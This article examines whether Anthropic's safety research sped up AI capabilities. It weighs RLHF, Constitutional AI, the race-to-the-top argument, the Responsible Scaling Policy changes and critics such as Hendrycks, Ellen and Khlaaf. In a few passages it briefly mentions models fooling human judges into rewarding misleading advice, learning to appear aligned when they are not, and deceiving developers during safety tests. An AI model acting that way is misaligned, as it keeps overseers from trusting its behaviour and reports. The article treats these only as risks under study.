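# Capabilities spillover from Anthropic's safety research

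## Safety research, capabilities research and the line between them

Capabilities spillover occurs when research meant to make artificial intelligence safer also makes it more powerful, raises its commercial value or speeds up its progress. Much of the argument concerns Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, because it builds some of the most capable AI in the world and gives safety as its reason for doing so. Critics say much of what Anthropic called safety research improved its products and sped up the whole field. The company replies that safety and usefulness largely go together.

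Both sides rely on a distinction between safety research and capabilities research, which is work meant to make AI systems generally better at tasks. The distinction is hard to apply, partly because of how developers train language models.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights, and training changes them in two main stages.

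In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is small when that probability was high and large when it was close to zero. The model learns grammar, chemistry and programming without being taught them as subjects, because they help it predict the text. *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026), published by the data-science software maker Posit, attributes a model's general knowledge and capabilities to this stage.

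A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as on an exam paper. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. Developers train the same network further on a smaller amount of chosen material, such as example answers to imitate or tasks to attempt. On these tasks, the model receives a numerical reward for good attempts, and learning from such rewards is called reinforcement learning. Many writers now call everything after pretraining "post-training".

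The best-known training methods that Anthropic presents as safety work belong to this second stage, as does a growing share of capabilities work. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report. A laboratory has to raise that money if it wants to do safety research on leading systems of its own.

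The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold of size or computing power for the term. It treats the boundary as moving with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give models, so a company can fall behind the frontier even if its models get no worse.

### Anthropic's founding and stated purpose

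Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei led the group as chief executive with his sibling Daniela Amodei as president. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, an article for Fortune magazine, that several former employees said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously and should not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

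In its funding announcement of May 2021, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and promised to work on reliability, tools for interpreting models and closer use of human feedback. Dario Amodei said the goal was research advances that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", so capability was part of the stated purpose from the start. The announcement also listed the team's earlier research, including the language model GPT-3, scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computing power) and learning from human preferences. The founders had done much of this work at OpenAI, so some of the influence that people credit to Anthropic, or blame on it, began there.

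Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose in its charter. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the successive versions of that purpose. In 2021 it was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions replaced that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market launch in November 2026, keeps the substance of the later wording. In every version the purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, and safety research as such is not mentioned.

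*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, states that the company's mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. It calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet", on the grounds that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier.

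### Three kinds of research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay of March 2023, divides the company's research into three areas.

| Area | Aim | Examples in the essay | Policy on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make AI systems generally better at any sort of task | More efficient language models; better reinforcement learning algorithms | Generally not published |
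| Alignment capabilities | Develop training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); Constitutional AI; debate; automated red-teaming; debiasing | None stated |
| Alignment science | Find out whether models are really aligned, and how well the training methods work | Mechanistic interpretability; using language models to evaluate language models; studies of how models generalize | None stated |

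RLHF trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In Constitutional AI, an AI judges and revises answers according to written principles, replacing much of the human labelling. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Anthropic compared alignment capabilities to the blue team in a security exercise, which builds the defences, and alignment science to the red team, which looks for holes in them.

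The essay sets a publishing policy only for capabilities research. Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish this work because it does not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities even without publication. It announced no such restraint for the other two areas, and described its focus as producing a steady stream of safety research of value to the AI community. It wrote that alignment capabilities techniques are often useful in practice and "economically valuable", but need not be, since a new algorithm might be too inefficient or might become useful only once models are more capable.

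The choice of label therefore matters when a method makes models both better behaved and better at their tasks. Calling the method capabilities research is a reason to keep it secret, and calling it alignment research removes that reason. The essay gives no procedure for deciding doubtful cases, but it does discuss one, the long-running dispute over whether RLHF "really" was safety research. Anthropic said that it was.

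### One method in two categories

RLHF shows why the dispute arose. A person comparing two answers to a programming question will mark down an answer that insults the reader or contains code that does not run, so a model trained on these judgements should become both more polite and more useful for programming. Politeness fits Anthropic's description of alignment capabilities. Producing working code is an improvement at a task, but it also fits, because the definition includes the word "helpful". An improvement to RLHF may also be a better reinforcement learning algorithm, which the essay lists under capabilities.

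Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) made this objection in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, before Anthropic's essay appeared. They argued that because users prefer smarter models, training on users' preferences about everyday tasks can amount to making models more generally intelligent. Their three cited examples included Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. They saw the same problem in truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration (being confident to the right degree) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, and they advised safety researchers to work on the other two.

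Researchers who worked on human feedback sometimes acknowledged, correctly, that the same method could both help safety research and advance capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialized feedback, includes a questionnaire on the balance between safety and capabilities. The researchers hoped that better RLHF would help with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. Asked how the work might hasten general capabilities, they answered that better reward modelling (training a model to score answers as people would) may lead to further capability gains in state-of-the-art systems.

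### Differential progress

Anthropic sorts research into three areas by its aim, but spillover concerns the effects of research. Differential progress is a standard based on effects, and work meets that standard if it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call an increase in general ability that comes with safety work a "capabilities externality", and they explain the idea with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better than A on some measure of safety but no better on general ability, while Model C does better on both. B is a clear gain, but C is harder to judge because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents and can also do more harm, through its own actions or in the hands of a malicious user. They ask researchers to measure how far each new method improves the safety metric and how far it shifts something that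 tracks general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

A safety method can be held to either of two standards. The milder one requires it to improve the balance of safety to capabilities, and the stricter one requires it to leave general capabilities roughly where they were. A method can meet the milder standard and still make AI much more powerful, so evidence that it improved the balance does not show that spillover was small. The "ratio" of safety to capabilities is also imprecise, since the two have no common unit.

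Anthropic adopted the milder form of the standard. In a 2023 essay, it said that a key goal was to "differentially accelerate" safety work, and acknowledged the risk that research motivated by safety might hasten the deployment of dangerous technologies. The essay includes no measure that outsiders could use to check the balance between these effects.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how closely results on safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers report progress, track general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika are among its co-authors, so it is not independent of their earlier paper. The team put models' results on twelve general tests of knowledge and reasoning on the same scale, then extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This component accounted for 70.8% of the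 variation among chat models, and each model's value on it served as its capabilities score. The team then computed the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated closely with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer could thus raise its "alignment" scores on either test by training a bigger model. But these correlations don't measure the effect of any single training method. They would be much the same whether alignment training raised ability or people preferred the answers of more capable models.

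### Four routes from safety work to faster AI

Tests on models also don't measure effects outside the models, in rival laboratories, markets and people's careers. Safety work can speed up AI development in at least four ways.

Capabilities spillover happens most directly through copying. One laboratory publishes a method that makes models more useful, and others adopt it to improve their own. Anthropic has sometimes invited this. For example, Askell and colleagues released Claude's constitution under terms that allow anyone to use it for any purpose without asking. These terms do not prove that a competitor copied it or gained anything by doing so.

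A method can also improve the company's own product without leaving the company, so keeping the method secret does not prevent this kind of spillover. Customers pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success allows Anthropic to do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over the industry.

A successful product encourages investors to fund similar companies and rivals to hurry out models that may owe nothing technical to the first. Anthropic's handling of the first Claude is consistent with concern about this effect. The company trained it in the spring of 2022, prioritized safety research over public release, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. The sums at stake have since become very large. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76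 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026 and later fell towards $1 trillion. Neither figure isolates the contribution of safety research.

The fourth route is the mission itself, which can attract talent and money before there is any method to copy or product to sell. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million funding round of May 2021, when the company expected to concentrate on research. Anthropic said its next round, of $580 million, would pay for large-scale infrastructure to explore and improve the safety properties of AI models. The announcements are weak evidence of why investors put money in, since they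 reflect how the company described itself to them. The effect of this route depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done and where the money would otherwise have gone. An engineer who would have joined another frontier company adds little to the total pace of AI compared with one who would have stayed out of the industry.

Each route calls for different evidence. Papers, citations and other developers' accounts of their methods help show whether a technique was copied, so they are the main evidence for scaling laws and RLHF. Tests of a model before and after a given kind of training help show whether that training improved the product. For coding agents, which work through programming tasks over many steps, revenue and the timing of rivals' releases are more useful. Hiring and funding histories are more useful for assessing the mission's pull on staff and funders. A finding about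 one route settles little about the others. For example, a method that no competitor copied may still have earned the money for the next, larger model.

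## Anthropic's case that safety and usefulness go together

Anthropic gives four arguments for doing safety research at the frontier and selling the results. It argues that some of this research is possible only on large models, that RLHF was safety research, that safer products give competitors a reason to invest in safety, and that a leading company can raise standards across the industry. Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

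### Safety research on large models

In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that researchers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study, and that nobody can foresee by thinking alone every way an AI system might fail. On this view, safety researchers need experiments. The company acknowledged that small, cheap models might in principle be enough for these experiments, but gave four reasons for thinking they are not.

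The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and researchers learn little if the models are too weak to find flaws in an argument. Researchers also need to know how a method's results change as models grow, because the models that worry them most do not exist yet. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce compelling evidence of it.

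Anthropic added that ordinary access to another company's model is not enough. A customer usually sends text to a model through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back, but interpretability researchers need to see the computations in between, and researchers who study fine-tuning or reinforcement learning need to change the weights. The company concluded that it had to develop such systems itself.

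Anthropic weighed the risk of hastening dangerous deployments against the risk of too much caution. If caution led the most safety-conscious researchers to work only on systems far behind the frontier, vital research would slow down dramatically.

Amodei (2026) made the same point about weak models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Looking back at the 2023 proposals to pause AI development, he wrote that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to work on their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas he considers current models an almost endless source of insight. The comparison supports the claim that some problems appear only in strong models. It also weakens Anthropic's 2023 argument that research on frontier models was already necessary. Researchers could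 develop methods such as Constitutional AI on the models of that period, but by Amodei's comparison they could learn little from them about the dangers that concern him now.

The argument justifies building frontier models only if safety researchers cannot get what they need from models built by others. An opponent can argue that they can, since some developers publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders study and retrain the models. Amodei himself proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can help assess training processes as well as finished models. Evaluators with such access could do some of the work that Anthropic said required its own models, although somebody would still have to build the models and grant the access.

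Safety researchers' findings must also arrive in time, and their benefits must outweigh any speed-up in capabilities that the research causes. Anthropic's essay describes three scenarios, in which making advanced AI safe is easy, difficult but achievable, or essentially impossible. The case for frontier research is strongest in the middle scenario, where experiments can lead to better methods. In the worst one, the company's role would be to show that safety methods fail and to warn others. But Anthropic cautions that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. Someone who expects the worst scenario can reply that proof of the danger might come only after a company has built the dangerous system.

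Even if every premise holds, the argument supports working near the frontier but gives little reason to lead it, since a lab a few months behind could study most of the same problems.

### RLHF as safety research

Anthropic argued that RLHF "really" was safety research partly by pointing to the methods that followed. It wrote that its work on Constitutional AI and AI-generated evaluations, and its continuing work on automated red-teaming and debate, would have been impossible without RLHF. Constitutional AI clearly builds on RLHF, since it keeps much of the same training process but has an AI make many of the comparisons between answers.

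This matters for safety because of the problem of scalable oversight. People may be unable to judge the work of a very capable model, or the model may fool them into rewarding misleading advice. Anthropic believes that AI systems will have to help judge this work, turning a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision. If that is right, RLHF was an early step towards supervising systems that people cannot check alone.

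The company's other reason was that such training makes models better assistants for alignment researchers by making them more honest and more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction. Even a knowledgeable model is a poor research assistant if it hides its mistakes.

Both reasons show that RLHF could benefit safety research, but neither shows that spillover was small. Chat assistants also grew out of RLHF, and a method can be a foundation for both safety research and a commercial industry. The word "really" in the dispute suggests it must be one or the other.

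The argument about research assistants also requires models to help alignment work more than capabilities work, or at least to help alignment early enough. An opponent would deny this, and parts of Anthropic's own account support that objection. In the same 2023 essay, the company warned that using AI in AI research could make the transition to advanced AI especially swift. It gave two early examples of this feedback loop, models that write code for AI researchers and Constitutional AI, which reduced the company's dependence on human feedback. So Anthropic counted one of its main alignment methods as something that might speed up AI research. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

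Opponents can also question whether methods that work on today's models will work on stronger ones. Anthropic treated this as an open question. It wrote that its methods might eventually produce models that appear aligned even on very hard tests, which could mean either that alignment had been easy or that the models had learned to appear aligned when they were not. It hoped interpretability would help distinguish the two. If the improvement does not carry over to stronger models, RLHF contributes much less to long-term safety, but its commercial value is unaffected.

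### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's third reason for counting RLHF as safety research leads to a market argument. Anthropic wrote that if alignment research makes models more valuable to people, showing this may encourage other developers to invest more in making their models safe and in detecting failures. A competitor need not care about safety for this to work, as long as it wants customers. In September 2026, Amodei described the aim as showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety.

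Spillover is part of the plan in this argument. Rivals learn that alignment training is profitable by seeing that it produces a better product, and they can then use it to improve their own. Anthropic can accept this if the extra safety matters more than the extra speed in AI development.

The argument depends on an overlap between the safety that customers pay for and the safety that prevents disasters, and that overlap is only partial. A company that uses a model to handle invoices wants it to follow instructions and admit when it is unsure, and both behaviors would also matter in a much more powerful system. But the company has little reason to pay extra for evidence that the model would not deceive its developers during a safety test. Measuring whether safety training improves performance therefore tests only part of the argument, because a training method can raise scores and sales without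 reducing the most serious risks.

Amodei himself has given an example of a safety measure that customers dislike. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. In this case, competition rewards companies with weaker safeguards.

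Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea that markets will reward safety without outside pressure. He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes which uses are profitable. In his view, a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He also points out that Anthropic is winning this race. Its success could mean that safety sells, but it could equally mean that customers choose Claude because it is good at programming. To support its argument, Anthropic would need evidence that customers chose it for its safety and that rivals responded by improving their own.

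### The race to the top

Amodei calls his broader theory of how Anthropic can influence other companies the "race to the top". In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes several ways it is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages competitors to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

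His most specific example is recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media, and he compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because many separate choices push companies in the same direction without anyone directing them.

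If a rival loses several good engineers because Anthropic publishes the results of its safety tests and the rival does not, it can avoid losing more by publishing its own. This costs relatively little, and the rival does not have to share Anthropic's beliefs about risk. The mechanism should therefore work best for practices that candidates can see and rivals can copy cheaply. It should work less well for expensive ones, such as delaying a model for months, because a rival may prefer to lose some recruits. A rival could also copy only the visible part of a practice. Amodei's account is plausible, but it is his own recollection, and he does not name the practices or the companies when he describes the mechanism.

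The same mechanism also brings engineers to Anthropic, where some of them will work on making models more capable. So a practice that raises standards elsewhere can also speed up Anthropic's capabilities work.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can pull others upward with more force, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension, with many mistakes, and that its record supports the strategy as a whole. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

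The footnote changes what Anthropic has to show. If a company in second place had no influence, the whole value of the race to the top would depend on leading. Since Amodei thinks it has some influence, the case for leading depends on how much more the company would gain by moving into first place, and whether that gain is worth the extra acceleration. An opponent could accept that Anthropic has influenced its rivals and still deny that it needed the best model to do so.

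The strategy also depends on the premise of Anthropic's "calculated bet". As the blog essay *Two Anthropics* describes it, if safety-minded companies are not at the frontier, companies that care less about safety will set it. An opponent can reply that the frontier might have moved more slowly with one fewer competitor.

The best-documented test of the race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy's third version, reports that Anthropic's own review of the results was mixed. The review found that the policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop similar frameworks and that the idea later entered state laws, including California's SB 53, but that the policy did not produce agreement about how risky particular models were. The spread of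 these frameworks is hard to credit to Anthropic's example alone, since the British government also asked leading companies for such policies before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. According to the same commentary, Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to hold back a potentially unsafe model when another company has already released one. That change weakens the case for a race to the top, because a leader that relaxes its standards when rivals do is partly following them.

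Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. He accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and in November he proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Karpf goes further and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

### The October 2026 reply

Amodei defended the company's record in a post on X on 21 October 2026. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic's response to the backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the post and summarized both men's lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

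Calvin had named nine actions that he thought fit poorly with Anthropic's stated purpose. Four directly concerned the pace of AI: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy internal spending to speed up AI research. The others concerned policy and public statements, including the changes to the scaling policy and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

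Amodei answered by listing nine choices from the past year that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and export controls, published an essay on AI policy, and clashed with the US Department of War. It had refused to sell to companies based in China, published extensive reports on its models, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The list also included the biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos-class models. Constantin reported that Anthropic had these models in February but made them generally available only in June, after strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it limited access to a few cyber defence partners. Amodei said the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

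Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The costs are evidence of sincerity, since a company that used safety only as advertising would have had little reason to bear them. They are weaker evidence about spillover, because most of the choices concern policy, sales or disclosure, and none shows how any piece of safety research affected the pace of AI. The Mythos delay slowed public access to a powerful model, but a company can continue its research while delaying a release.

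Amodei replied that the activities in Calvin's four points about pace were ordinary business and came before his call to slow frontier AI development. He thereby answered a charge of inconsistency, but did not dispute that chips, computing power and automated research make AI advance faster. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, including the remark about second place.

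The reply is also hard to reconcile with the argument that safety is good for business. Adopting a safety measure shows commitment if it costs revenue, but rivals then need some other reason to copy it. They have a commercial reason if the measure pays for itself, but then adopting it is no sacrifice. Anthropic can hold both positions by applying them to different measures, since training that makes Claude more reliable may pay for itself while strict biological safeguards may cost revenue. Its theory then has to rely on recruitment, public pressure or law to get rivals to adopt the measures that lose money.

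### Defences from staff

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, defended the company in a response to Remmelt Ellen's 2025 essay, which accused Anthropic's founders of speeding up AI. He thought many of the essay's factual claims were wrong. Unlike Ellen, he also thought that Anthropic had published important safety research and that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. He said he had written down conditions under which he would resign, including concluding that Anthropic was bad for the world on balance. He did not give a detailed rebuttal, and outsiders cannot check part of his reasoning because it rested on information that is not public. His willingness to leave gives his judgement some weight, but employees who reach the opposite conclusion are more likely to have left already.

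Joe Carlsmith, a co-author of Claude's constitution, was more tentative when he explained his move from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that working at the company might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He was not confident of this, but he found it plausible enough to go and learn more first-hand.

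## The critics' case that the safety label covers capabilities work

Anthropic's critics make three charges, often without distinguishing them. The mislabelling charge is that Anthropic's researchers, or its founders when they worked at OpenAI, described capabilities work as safety research. The side-effects charge is that the research was about safety but also made AI more powerful. The reputation charge is that Anthropic's reputation for safety brought it the staff, money and tolerance it needed to race its competitors. Each can be true without the others. For example, a company could describe every paper accurately and still use its reputation to recruit engineers for a race.

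### What would refute each charge

The mislabelling charge is persuasive in large part because Anthropic's own categories are loose enough that almost any product improvement can count as alignment work. Commercial success does not prove the charge, since people who set out to solve a safety problem may also produce something that sells. Planning documents would be better evidence. The charge would fail if they showed that researchers chose a project to solve a particular safety problem, and if the resulting method made models safer than extra capability alone would have.

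Critics who make the side-effects charge can accept that the researchers were sincere. They argue that publishing a method such as RLHF gave every laboratory a better product and more money for larger models, while the safety benefit may not carry over to the systems that matter most. Anthropic's defenders could refute the charge by showing that rivals did not use the method, that rivals would have found it on their own at about the same time, or that the gain in safety was worth the faster progress.

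Critics also charge that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts engineers who would refuse to work for an ordinary AI company, brings in money from investors who fear AI, and spares it opposition from campaigners who would oppose another competitor. This could be true even if none of its safety research had spilled over into capabilities. The charge would fail if the engineers would otherwise have joined another frontier company, ordinary investors would have supplied the money, and campaigners treated Anthropic as harshly as its rivals.

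### Doubts at the founding

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, worried that his investment would signal approval of the company. Around that time he discussed the problem with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, turned down a chance to invest. He later said he had mainly wanted to avoid endorsing Anthropic's plans or taking part in work he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also expected that a financial stake would bias him in the company's favour.

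Tallinn has since defended his investment, arguing that AI founders with a strong record have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he hadn't. He added that he spends his proceeds from AI investments on AI safety. But he thought it plausible, though unclear, that investors who shared the founders' concerns had helped with early recruiting. If he is right, the charge about Anthropic's reputation is weak for funding but stronger for recruiting. Because he was defending his own investment, his concession about recruiting is more persuasive than his claim about funding.

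### A test for side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for measurements of both safety and general capabilities. These measurements offer a way to check the charge that safety research advances capabilities as a side effect.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs, such as a picture of something absent from an image classifier's training data. A common score for this is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unusual picture as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary one. They plotted detection scores against accuracy on ImageNet and found that ordinary models got better at detecting anomalies as they became more accurate. A researcher could therefore raise the safety score by building a better classifier, an improvement that would have come anyway as the field advanced.

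They give no formula, but the comparison amounts to a subtraction. Let *f(C)* be the safety score of an ordinary model with capability *C*. If a method moves a model from capability *C₀* and safety score *S₀* to *C₁* and *S₁*, the differential gain is

*D = (S₁ − S₀) − [f(C₁) − f(C₀)]*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models gain one point in anomaly detection for every two points of accuracy. A method that adds four points of accuracy and five of detection has a differential gain of three, because the extra accuracy explains the other two. If it added ten points of accuracy instead, its differential gain would be zero. Some real methods improved anomaly detection with little effect on accuracy, so researchers can separate the two, at least in this case.

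Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered objections that closely resemble Anthropic's case for working at the frontier. Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many important problems can already be studied and get too little work, and that safety researchers could leave capabilities to the rest of the field and use the stronger models when they arrive. Other teams might argue that they must stay ahead because they have the purest motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it highly doubtful that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and were not convinced that racing would reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety.

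Anthropic answers the first reply by saying that waiting wastes time and that outsiders may not get enough access to other companies' models. The test can't settle that disagreement, because it only compares a model before and after one change. Even when criticizing RLHF, Hendrycks and Mazeika relied on argument and did not report the two measurements. Their paper therefore offers a way to test the side-effects charge but doesn't prove it against Anthropic.

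### Ellen's essay of 2025

Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, combined all three charges in a 2025 essay. He argued that Anthropic's founders had acted "in effect as moderate accelerationists", people who speed up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so. He called the essay "not a balanced analysis", writing that Anthropic's staff had already made their own case well and that he wanted to supply a clear case against it. He left out other good things they had done, which he said felt unfair, and skipped the details of their safety research because he gave it little or no weight.

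Ellen objected that the founders had scaled up the GPT models at OpenAI and then started a company that competed on capabilities. He also objected that Anthropic had lobbied for weak rules, built ties with the American military, and promoted cheap fixes for speculative dangers while neglecting existing ones that would cost more to address. He based his conclusion mostly on the first two objections, arguing that each of those actions had sped up the arrival of powerful AI so much that nothing Anthropic did later could compensate.

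Ellen argued that the founders were really doing capabilities research, citing how they introduced their papers. The 2017 paper on RLHF, co-written by Dario Amodei and his later co-founder Tom Brown, opened by explaining how people could train systems on complex tasks while giving feedback on less than one percent of their interactions. Ellen saw this as an emphasis on making AI useful at low cost. But the same passage describes the problem as communicating complex goals to machines, which is also a central problem in alignment. Researchers routinely advertise practical uses in their opening lines, so these lines are weak evidence of why they chose the project.

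Ellen's other evidence fits the side-effects charge better. He quoted the journalist Karen Hao. Amodei told her in 2019 that his team wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. If that was why the founders built larger models, they had a safety aim and pursued it by increasing capabilities.

He also attacked the claim that scaling first would give researchers time to make the models safe. In his view, the founders mostly used RLHF to fix superficial problems, many of which any company would have fixed under pressure from customers and regulators. He pointed to Microsoft, whose staff adjusted their chatbot after its early behaviour alarmed the public. If commercial pressure would have led other companies to similar training, the founders' work on it changed less, so they deserve less credit for safety and less of the blame. Ellen can keep both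 claims only if the founders made the method available much earlier than others would have.

Another defence was that using available computing power early would make progress smoother and prevent a sudden jump later. Ellen replied that someone who only wanted to win the race could say the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman had made this argument and then, once chips were scarce, sought huge investments to make more. This is a good reason not to treat the argument as evidence of anyone's motives, but it does not show that smoother progress would be worthless.

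On reputation, Ellen described a pattern he thought had occurred about three times, in which founders voice concern about safety, attract worried engineers and early funding, and then come to depend on large technology companies for computing power and investment. He criticized the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for continuing to recommend jobs at Anthropic. In a footnote he accepted a correction that its job board listed only Anthropic roles at least vaguely related to safety, but he warned that Anthropic could move people hired for those roles to capabilities or product work. He offered no records of what these recruits went on to do, which would test that warning.

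One reader replied that if people who worry about AI refuse to do capabilities work, they mainly leave it to people who worry less, and that any delay would be a smaller and less important effect. This defence depends on worried researchers making different decisions once they are inside a company. Ellen thought their presence was itself harmful because it made the danger harder to recognize. He wrote that if Meta's accelerationists had built the GPT models instead, the safety community would at least have understood its situation.

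### Present harms and the weakened safety policy

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, rejects the earlier critics' assumption that the most important danger is a future catastrophe. After Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, she said that since its first safety policy the company had focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She thought Anthropic was now dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. Criminals had already used Claude for fraud and attempts to create malware, and cybersecurity researchers reported that it had been used to steal Mexican government data.

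Khlaaf's criticism is closest to the mislabelling charge, but she thinks "safety" left out much of what a safety engineer should prevent, whereas Ellen thinks it covered work that made AI more powerful. Khlaaf's criticism would be weaker if Anthropic's safety work had reduced everyday errors and misuse. Anthropic can point to its research on honesty and debiasing, and to its efforts to stop misuse. Its tests for dangerous biological capabilities are weaker evidence against her criticism, because a model could pass them and still give a customer false information.

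Khlaaf's demand also conflicts with the test Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Reducing everyday errors usually raises a model's accuracy, which they count as a general capability, while blocking questions about biological weapons adds almost nothing to its abilities. So Anthropic could expect more spillover from doing more of what Khlaaf wants than from concentrating on catastrophic misuse.

Critics who worry about catastrophe objected to the policy change for another reason. Anthropic argued that keeping its commitments unilaterally would put it behind other developers without reducing the overall risk by much. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter article from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit directed by Hendrycks, responds that weaker commitments speed up development, and that the faster race gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments again.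 Anthropic may be right about the effect of acting alone, but a company that follows this reasoning will slow down only if its rivals do.

### The resignations of September 2026

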